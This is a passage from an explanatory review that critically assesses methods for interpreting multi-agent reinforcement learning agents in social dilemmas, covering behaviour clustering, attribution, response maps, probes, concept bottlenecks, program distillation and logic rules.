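Other-play, which relabels the colours during training, removed conventions of this kind. The best agent trained with it tended to use colour hints to tell its partner to save a card, or to prepare for a more specific hint about rank. The researchers based this interpretation partly on playing with the agent themselves.

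The matrices average over all the situations in which a hint was given, which can hide how an agent uses the hint. Suppose one agent responds to a blue hint by playing its first card when the blue stack is ready for it and discarding it otherwise. If each case occurs half the time, its row in the matrix will look the same as if it played or discarded at random.

The matrices also don't show that the hint caused the response. A partner may give blue hints mainly in situations where the agent would have played its first card anyway. Researchers could test for this by stopping a game after the hint, replacing the hint with another truthful one, and checking whether the agent's next move changes. The recording of an influencer in Cleanup whose movements seemed to signal new apples needs a similar check.

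The data also come only from games between agents that trained together. If an agent's usual partner never gives a certain hint, the matrix doesn't show how the agent would respond to it, though a new partner might give that hint often.

### Grouping recorded play

In these tests, researchers chose in advance which behaviour to look for. Omidshafiei, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Rewards*, tried to find distinct kinds of behaviour automatically. Their method, MOHBA, uses only recordings of what the agents did in each situation. Unlike attribution and probing, which examine the network itself, it needs no access to the policies, and it doesn't use rewards either. It works as follows:

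1. One network summarizes each recorded episode as a list of numbers that describes the group's joint behaviour. Another produces a separate list for each agent.
2. A third network tries to reproduce each agent's actions from the situation and that agent's list. Training improves these predictions and keeps the individual lists closely related to the joint one.
3. Episodes with similar lists form clusters, which researchers interpret by looking at the episodes in them.

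In the first test, three agents earned rewards by moving to any of three hills. The researchers collected 25,000 episodes from 50 training runs. Two of these runs ended with similar returns but different behaviour. MOHBA's summaries showed that one agent behaved the same way in both runs, while the other two went to different hills in each run.

In a second game, two agents could each go to region A or region B, and they earned rewards unless both chose B. Across runs, each agent learned to use both regions, which allows four combinations. MOHBA found only the three rewarding ones, so it had captured how the agents coordinated their choices. It also showed that in one unstable run, one agent kept choosing the same region while the other repeatedly switched.

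To check their clustering method against human judgment, Omidshafiei and colleagues used policies from OpenAI's hide-and-seek game, which people had already labelled "running and chasing", "fort building", "ramp use" and "ramp defense". They recorded 100 episodes of each policy, mixed them, removed the labels and clustered the episodes. The clusters matched the labels well, but the comparison was visual and the policies came from clearly different stages of training, so the test doesn't show whether the method can detect subtle differences.

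The summaries also lose information. In the hill game, the researchers divided episodes into five equal-sized groups by how far apart the agents ended up. A small network given only the joint summary classified 54% of episodes correctly, which is well above the 20% expected by chance but far from reliable.

Clustering can show that a group has several ways of earning the same return, or that its behaviour changed during training. But it can't separate policies that acted alike in the recordings. The three Harvest agents would fall into one cluster unless some recordings included the changed circumstances that make them act differently.

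### Ability profiles of contest entries

Tešić and colleagues tried to infer from scores alone which cooperative abilities the entries in the 2023 Melting Pot contest had. The contest tested agents with unfamiliar partners in 51 scenarios, and its organizers had marked which of 16 demands, such as reciprocity or forgiveness, each scenario included. If an entry's scores fell whenever a scenario required reciprocity, Tešić and colleagues inferred that the entry probably lacked that ability.

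The researchers removed three demands that duplicated others, then kept only those that went with lower scores, since a demand is supposed to make a scenario harder. Seven remained: reciprocity, forgiveness, teaching, following conventions, dealing with newcomers, being a visitor and acting under time pressure. For each entry, the model estimates an ability $\theta_j$ for every demand $j$ and a "base chance" $\rho$ for demands that are absent. The predicted score, on a scale from 0 to 1, is

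$$\Lambda = \prod_{j=1}^{7}\lambda_j, \qquad \lambda_j = \begin{cases}\theta_j & \text{if demand } j \text{ is present},\\ \rho & \text{if it is absent.}\end{cases}$$

The factors multiply, so strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in another. Two of the entries show how to read the estimates. The last two columns are calculated from the formula.

| Entry | Base chance | Reciprocity | Predicted score, no demands | Predicted score, reciprocity only |
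|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team 1, entry 3 | 0.837 | 0.416 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Team 4, entry 17 | 0.806 | 0.834 | 0.22 | 0.23 |

The Team 1 entry does better when a scenario makes no demands, but its predicted score halves when reciprocity is required. The Team 4 entry does about equally well in both cases. The paper describes the base chance as the probability of success without any demands, but the formula raises it to the seventh power in that case. Small differences in the base chance therefore have a large effect on the predicted score. A base chance of 0.85 gives a score of 0.32, and one of 0.74 gives 0.12.

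To measure accuracy, the researchers averaged scores over blocks of five episodes, fitted the model to 80% of the blocks and used it to predict the rest. For most entries, the model predicted better than the entry's average score did. Two less interpretable machine-learning methods were slightly more accurate. No method predicted well for several entries, so the researchers interpreted profiles only where the model explained more than 25% of the variation in scores.

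The accuracy test is also easier than it sounds. Most entries had 16 blocks per scenario, and the model was fitted to 653 of their 816 blocks. Since 653 isn't a multiple of 16, the model must have been tested on further episodes of at least some scenarios used to fit it. This makes the result weaker evidence that a profile would predict behaviour in a new situation.

Higher-scoring entries did not consistently have stronger prosocial abilities. They were stronger in some, but some lower-scoring entries did better on reciprocity, following conventions and dealing with newcomers. Entries hardly differed in teaching, forgiveness or acting under time pressure. A higher base chance distinguished the high-scoring entries more clearly, so much of their advantage came from scenarios that didn't require these abilities. Tešić and colleagues suggest that some teams had specialized in situations where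 cooperation brought no benefit. That is plausible, but general skill at collecting rewards would produce the same pattern.

The choice of demands also limits the conclusion. If most entries were good at some form of cooperation, scenarios that required it might not have had lower scores, so the analysis would have dropped that demand. The researchers acknowledge that the excluded demands may reflect important abilities.

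Time pressure, choosing partners and ostracism also occurred in exactly the same scenarios, and the researchers kept only the label "time pressure". An entry with a low estimate for time pressure might therefore be slow, choose its partners badly, or fail to exclude defectors. To find out which, researchers would need scenarios that include one of these demands without the others.

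## What can be seen inside the policy networks?

Besides observing a trained network's behaviour, researchers can read every weight and record the activations, the numbers that the network's units produce on the way from an observation to an action. But these numbers have no labels. Suppose one agent in Harvest leaves the last apple because it is ahead of the others, and another leaves it because an enforcer is near. Their activations must differ somewhere, but researchers can't read either agent's reason directly from the numbers.

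### Why a group is harder to read than a single agent

Many agents in social dilemmas have recurrent networks, which carry a list of numbers $h$ from one step to the next:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, o_t), \qquad a_t \sim \pi(a \mid h_t).$$

The action depends on the current observation $o_t$ and on the information from earlier observations stored in $h$. An agent that punishes defection can therefore respond differently to the same image depending on what its partner did fifty steps earlier. Agents that act alone can also have memory, but in a social dilemma much of the useful history concerns other agents.

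A network's behavior also depends on its partners' policies. Suppose an agent in Cleanup would go to the river if nobody else cleaned, but its partners always clean. The weights that would send it to the river then have no visible effect in any recorded game.

The training data change as the co-players learn. *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Weng and Lee, 2026) gives an example from a Prisoner's Dilemma on a grid, where four cooperating neighbours may indicate stable cooperation early in training but may be a chance event among defectors later. The finished network has one set of weights for both periods, so part of what it learned may reflect how co-players used to behave.

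Finally, the cause of one agent's behaviour or reward may lie in another agent's network. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (Grupen, 2023) illustrates this with a small game. Each of two agents chooses one of two levers and gets a reward of 1 if its choice is correct. If both are correct, agent 1 then chooses between doors and gets another 1 for the correct door. The table gives the expected rewards with two doors when one agent has to guess.

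| What the agent has to guess | Agent 1's reward | Agent 2's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 1 |
| Agent 1 guesses the lever | 1 | 1 |
| Agent 2 guesses the lever | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Agent 1 guesses the door | 1.5 | 1 |

Agent 1 loses as much when agent 2 misreads the levers as when agent 1 misreads the doors. A researcher who examined only agent 1's network would find no fault that explains the loss caused by agent 2.

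### Attributing an action to parts of the observation

Attribution methods divide a network's output among the features of its observation. SHAP, a common one, measures how the output changes when other recorded values replace a feature's actual value. It averages this change over all the orders in which the features could be filled in with their actual values.

Take an invented agent in Cleanup that walks to the river with probability 0.9 when there is a lot of waste and nobody else is cleaning. With typical values for both features, the probability is 0.1. It is 0.3 if only the waste has its actual value, and 0.1 if only the absence of cleaners does. The waste then receives

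$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(0.3-0.1)+(0.9-0.1)\big] = 0.5,$$

and the absence of cleaners receives 0.3. Together they account for the whole increase of 0.8. But the two scores don't reveal that the absence of cleaners matters only when there is waste.

Mi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Complex Collective Behaviors from Simple Rewards*, applied SHAP to prey agents that had learned to move in herds. Prey received a reward of −1 when a predator touched them and a small penalty for moving, while predators received +1 for a touch. Prey got no direct reward for gathering. In an analysis of 50 prey over 500 steps, the position of the nearest predator had the most influence on how a prey turned, while the prey's acceleration hardly depended on its observation.

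They then retrained the agents without some of the features. Prey that couldn't observe their neighbours' orientation still moved together, but prey that couldn't observe relative positions did not. This is evidence that herding requires relative positions, but it doesn't establish how the original network used them, because a network retrained without a feature may learn a different way of doing the same thing.

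SHAP also gave different scores to the horizontal and vertical parts of a position, although the open area had no preferred direction. Mi and colleagues suspect that the recorded movements were uneven. Attribution scores therefore depend on the games researchers take their data from, which is a particular problem when different partners change those games.

### How prey form a herd

Attribution explains one agent's decision at one moment. To explain the herd's behavior, Mi and colleagues placed an imaginary prey at every point on the map, calculated what it would observe there, and recorded the policy's response, producing what they call an Agent Response Map. The real agents couldn't see the imaginary one, so it didn't affect their behavior.

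The map showed an abrupt change in turning along the predators' Voronoi boundary, where the two nearest predators are equally far away. Prey on either side of this boundary turned in different directions to escape. The prey gathered near the boundary, followed it when the predators moved, and returned to it after a disturbance. Their average distance from it settled at about 0.05, compared with about 0.10 for three hand-written models of flocking.

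This explains how a group can form when each agent responds mainly to danger. Several prey avoiding the same predators can end up in the same place without any preference for company. The explanation fits the open area well. In a walled area, prey swirled instead, and the researchers had to fix the predator's apparent position to isolate the effect of the walls.

The method also worked for a cooperative task in which robots had to fill a target shape. The map showed the critic's estimated returns were highest in the empty centre, and this peak moved towards the edge as the centre filled.

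Mi and colleagues' predator and prey networks had no recurrent memory, so a single observation determined their response. For an agent with memory, researchers would also have to decide what the imaginary agent had experienced before it appeared. In Cleanup, for example, an agent's response at the river might depend on whether the others had cleaned during the last hundred steps.

### What researchers have done and what they propose

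Other methods examine the activations directly. In *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025) recommend applying methods developed for image and language models to groups of agents. They favour methods that work on already trained networks, because redesigning a network to make it readable can limit what it learns. Their paper has no experiments, and most of the successes they cite come from other settings.

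| Method | Result cited in the paper | Proposed use with several agents |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probes | insights into AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by self-play | follow what each agent learns during training |
| Activation steering | changed which goals an agent favoured | make agents more cooperative or divide goals among them |
| Sparse autoencoders | found interpretable features in language models | group agents with similar roles |
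| Circuit discovery | traced how networks perform addition | find the part of a shared network that chooses actions |

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a frozen network's activations. To test whether an agent represents its partner as a defector, researchers could label recorded steps by the partner's type and fit

$$\hat p = \sigma(w^\top h + b),$$

where $h$ is the list of activations, $\hat p$ is the estimated probability that the partner is a defector, and $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. High accuracy in new games would show that the activations contain this information.

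Finding information in a policy network's activations with a probe wouldn't show that the policy uses it. A network that receives everyone's rewards as inputs may still carry them in its activations even when its actions depend only on the apples. A probe for defection might also detect something that accompanies it, such as an empty orchard, so researchers would need games in which the two occur separately. AlphaZero is a multi-agent case in the sense that chess has two players, but its opponent always wants the opposite result, so it provides little evidence about whether probes can distinguish a partner that will cooperate from one that won't.

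Interventions test whether the information affects the action. In activation patching, researchers copy activations from one game into another. They could take an agent's memory from a game in which its partner defected and insert it into an otherwise identical game in which the partner cooperated. If the agent then defects, the copied numbers contain something that affects its choice. Steering instead adds a fixed list of numbers $v$ to the activations:

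$$h' = h + c\,v,$$

where $c$ sets the strength. Researchers might calculate $v$ as the average difference between the activations of an agent with a cooperator and with a defector.

Both interventions can create combinations of activations that never occur in a real game, so a changed action may only mean that the network has stopped working properly. The other agents also respond to the changed action, so researchers need to measure the intervention's effect on the agent's next move separately from its effect on the group's later return. A vector that makes an agent clean more might have nothing to do with cooperation in general and have no effect in Harvest.

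A sparse autoencoder tries to find useful features without labels. It learns a dictionary of directions $d_k$ and represents each list of activations as a sum of a few of them:

$$h \approx b + \sum_k f_k d_k, \qquad \text{with most } f_k = 0.$$

Training reduces the error in reconstructing $h$ and penalizes using many directions. Researchers then look at situations where a particular $f_k$ is high and try to name the feature. For example, one feature might be active only when another agent is within range of the fining beam.

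The names given to features are still interpretations, which researchers have to test by intervening in the network. Comparing agents is difficult because the twelfth feature in one agent's dictionary may not match the twelfth in another's. A dictionary based on games with cooperators may also lack a feature for a partner's betrayal. Poupart and colleagues warn more generally that explanations of networks can be illusory and often predict little, and that researchers have no correct explanations to check them against.

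### Activations in a Prisoner's Dilemma

None of the studies discussed here traces, unit by unit, how agents trained in a social dilemma choose a cooperative or selfish action. Weng and Lee come closest for ordinary networks, because they recorded hidden activations and predicted returns as cooperation broke down.

The researchers placed 900 agents on a 30-by-30 grid, where each played a Prisoner's Dilemma with its four neighbours. All the agents shared one Q-learning network with 96 hidden units, which took as input the previous actions of an agent and its neighbours. They varied how randomly the agents acted during training, then stopped the learning and tested all the agents at the same low level of randomness.

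More exploration in training led to less cooperation afterwards. The average gap between the predicted returns of cooperating and defecting shrank towards zero, although the predictions remained stable. Weng and Lee conclude that the network had converged to a poor solution rather than failed to converge.

The size of the gap also helps to show how strongly an agent prefers one action over the other. At the randomness used in testing, an agent with a gap of 0.02 in favour of defection would still cooperate about 45% of the time, so a gap close to zero indicates near indifference. The cooperation rate alone wouldn't distinguish a population of such agents from one in which nearly half the agents always cooperated.

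The hidden activations are harder to interpret. Weng and Lee divided them into two clusters and measured how distinct the clusters were. At moderate exploration, the clusters became more distinct while cooperation fell, so distinct clusters didn't mean that the network separated cooperation from defection.

This measure has another problem. An observation consists of five earlier actions with two possible values each, so only 32 observations are possible, and a trained network can produce at most 32 patterns of hidden activations. How distinct the clusters look must depend partly on how often each observation occurred, not just on what the network had learned.

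Weng and Lee attribute the loss of cooperation to the shared network's representations. Their best evidence is that cooperation became less sensitive to exploration when they added the current level of exploration and the progress of training to the network's inputs. They also split the agents among ten networks, which partly reversed the decline at high exploration. This comparison is weak because these agents cooperated so little to begin with that Weng and Lee had to define collapse as cooperation below 15%, compared with 55% for the single network. The researchers didn't test whether changing hidden activations would change the agents' choices.

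### Policies that pass through named concepts

Instead of searching for meaning in a finished network, researchers can require some of its units to have a meaning from the start. Grupen does this with concept bottleneck policies, which work in two stages. One part of the network estimates a list of concepts $\hat c$ from the observation, such as where a teammate is and which way it is facing. The other part chooses an action from that list alone:

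$$\hat c = f(o), \qquad a \sim \pi^{\text{act}}(a \mid \hat c).$$

Training minimizes the usual reinforcement learning loss plus a penalty for wrong estimates,

$$L = L_{\text{RL}} + \lambda L_C,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the importance of accurate concepts. The simulator supplies the correct values during training.

Researchers can then replace a single estimate, for example with zero, and measure the effect on reward. If replacing an agent's estimates about a teammate lowers the team's reward, the agent was using those estimates. Grupen classifies an agent as lazy if replacing its estimates about itself leaves the team's reward unchanged.

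In a cooking game, these tests separated teams that coordinated from teams whose members acted independently. The coordinating agents relied heavily on which way their teammate was facing. In a capture-the-flag game, one agent depended on its own flag and the opposing attacker, while its teammate depended on both flags and both opponents. Grupen identifies the first as a defender and the second as an attacker.

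Grupen also applied the method to Cleanup, comparing how replacing each concept changed all the agents' rewards and drawing a graph that linked replacements with similar effects. The strongest link joined agent 1's estimate of the nearest pollution with its estimate of agent 4's orientation. He reports that such graphs can reveal which agents free-ride and which provide a public service, but a link means only that two replacements have similar effects. In the lever game with two doors, agent 1's guess at the door and agent 2's guess at the lever lead to equal losses, but with ten doors the losses are 0.9 and 0.5, respectively.

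The coordination test can also miss agents that coordinate without observing each other. In another of Grupen's experiments, pursuers that couldn't see their teammates learned fixed roles, with each approaching the target from its own side. Removing information about teammates can't affect these pursuers, because they don't receive any.

Disabling an agent that overharvests in a social dilemma could increase the group's reward, so the test for laziness should consider the direction of the change as well as its size.

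Researchers know what each unit in a concept bottleneck is supposed to represent, which isn't the case with ordinary activations. But a unit's estimate of its concept can carry extra information. A slight difference between two estimates of the same position might encode something the designer never named. The designer also has to choose the concepts in advance. A Harvest policy with concepts for apples and positions but none for others' rewards couldn't explicitly represent guilt, and any dependence on those rewards would have to pass through the other concepts.

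Grupen reports that these policies perform about as well as ordinary ones. This suggests that policies can be made readable without losing much reward, at least where a simulator can supply the right concepts.

### Translating a network into a short program

Distillation leaves the original network as it is and trains a simpler policy to imitate it. The simpler policy might be a decision tree, which reaches an action through a series of yes-or-no questions, or a linear formula that adds up weighted inputs. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) produced about 40,000 such policies for single-agent tasks.

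The more successful methods let the simple policy play and recorded what the original network would have done in each situation the simple policy reached. Imitating only the original network's own games worked less well, probably because the simple policy's mistakes led it into situations missing from those games.

The researchers converted every policy into a plain program with each calculation written out. As substitutes for human readability, they measured the time needed to calculate an action and the size of the whole program. Trees took less time because each decision uses only part of the tree, but a small neural network could have a smaller program than a tree.

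The cost in performance depended on the task.

| Task | Numbers in an observation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 8 | more readable policies lost no reward up to a point; a small neural network gave the best trade-off |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | some fairly readable policies solved the task |
| Pong | 20 | only policies above a minimum level of readability solved the game; a tree gave the best trade-off |
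| Seaquest | 180 | no distilled policy solved the game |

The effect of readability on a policy's performance varies. In Pong, a simpler policy may have generalized better because it had less capacity to fit irrelevant details. The number of values in an observation was the best predictor of how readable a good policy could be.

This is discouraging for Cleanup and Harvest, where an agent sees 225 squares, each of which may contain several things. The Atari policies also received lists of objects instead of raw images, so someone had already made the input partly readable.

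A distilled policy that closely imitates the original may still behave differently in a group. If it agrees with the original on 99% of 1,000 steps, it still takes about ten different actions. If even one of those counts as a defection, a grim-trigger partner would stop cooperating for good. A fair test would therefore measure the share of matching actions and also compare the group's behaviour before and after the distilled policy replaces the original agent.

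A solver can check whether any observation within a specified range leads a small program to take a certain action, a test that recorded games can't provide. For example, researchers could check whether a Harvest agent ever eats the last apple in a patch. Kohler and colleagues found that the time needed for such checks rose steeply as neural networks became less readable by the team's measures. However, the result applies only to the distilled program unless that program replaces the original network.

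### Logical rules from recorded actions

Inductive logic programming searches for short rules that reproduce recorded actions. Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, applied it to two games with several agents. The procedure is as follows:

1. Researchers record what an agent observed and did.
2. They translate each observation into statements that they have defined by hand, such as "a requested shelf is two cells to the north".
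3. A program searches for the shortest set of rules that leads from these statements to the recorded actions.

In a game where two agents deliver shelves in a warehouse, one learned rule is to turn right if the agent is carrying a requested shelf and a delivery point lies at least one cell to the east. A person can understand this rule immediately, but still has to check how much of the agents' behaviour such rules cover.

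By the end of training, the rules included the agent's actual action on almost 30% of steps, up from about 8% at the start. They fitted shelf loading much better than movement, perhaps because there are many ways to reach the same place. The same rules fitted less well in larger warehouses.

The measure is also lenient, because it doesn't penalize rules for allowing other actions as well. Rules that allowed all four actions in every situation would score 100%. These rules scored 30%, so they are more useful as clues to parts of the policy than as a description of the whole policy.

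In the second game, two agents defend a target from an adversary that doesn't know which of two landmarks is the target. To compare two agents' rules, the researchers took all the actions that either set recommended and calculated the share that only one set recommended. The two defenders' rules differed almost as much from each other as from the adversary's. Veronese and colleagues think that each defender learned to cover a different landmark. The rules also kept changing after the returns had levelled off, so returns alone wouldn't have shown that the policies were still changing.

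In Cleanup, a similar comparison might distinguish cleaners from agents that stay in the apple field, but Veronese and colleagues didn't test a social dilemma. The hand-made statements would have to include whatever the policy depends on, as would the concepts in a bottleneck.

### Is it enough to examine behaviour?

Someone who only wants to predict what an agent will do may see little reason to examine its network. For example, Mi and colleagues use a response map to explain herding without looking at any activations, and behavioural tests can distinguish guilt from fear of fines without identifying any hidden unit. Every internal method described here also eventually needs a behavioural check, because a label on a group of activations is useful only if it predicts what the agent does.

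Observing behaviour can be enough to describe a policy completely when the policy has few possible inputs. For example, researchers could list the probability that a trained network cooperates after each of Weng and Lee's 32 observations. This table would predict the agent's choices, but it wouldn't explain why training produced those probabilities.

A recurrent policy could respond differently to every history of play, so listing all its responses soon becomes impossible. Each round of a Prisoner's Dilemma has four possible outcomes, which gives about 1.1 trillion possible histories after 20 rounds. The number is far larger in Cleanup, and researchers can test only the circumstances they think of.

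For now, behavioural tests provide stronger evidence about agents in social dilemmas than internal methods do. Behavioural tests have directly distinguished between some of the relevant explanations, while much of the work on activations has only been proposed or was done on other kinds of task. Internal methods could still help by suggesting which circumstances to test. For example, if researchers used a probe and found that a Harvest agent represents the distance to its nearest neighbour, they would know to vary that distance in a behavioural test.
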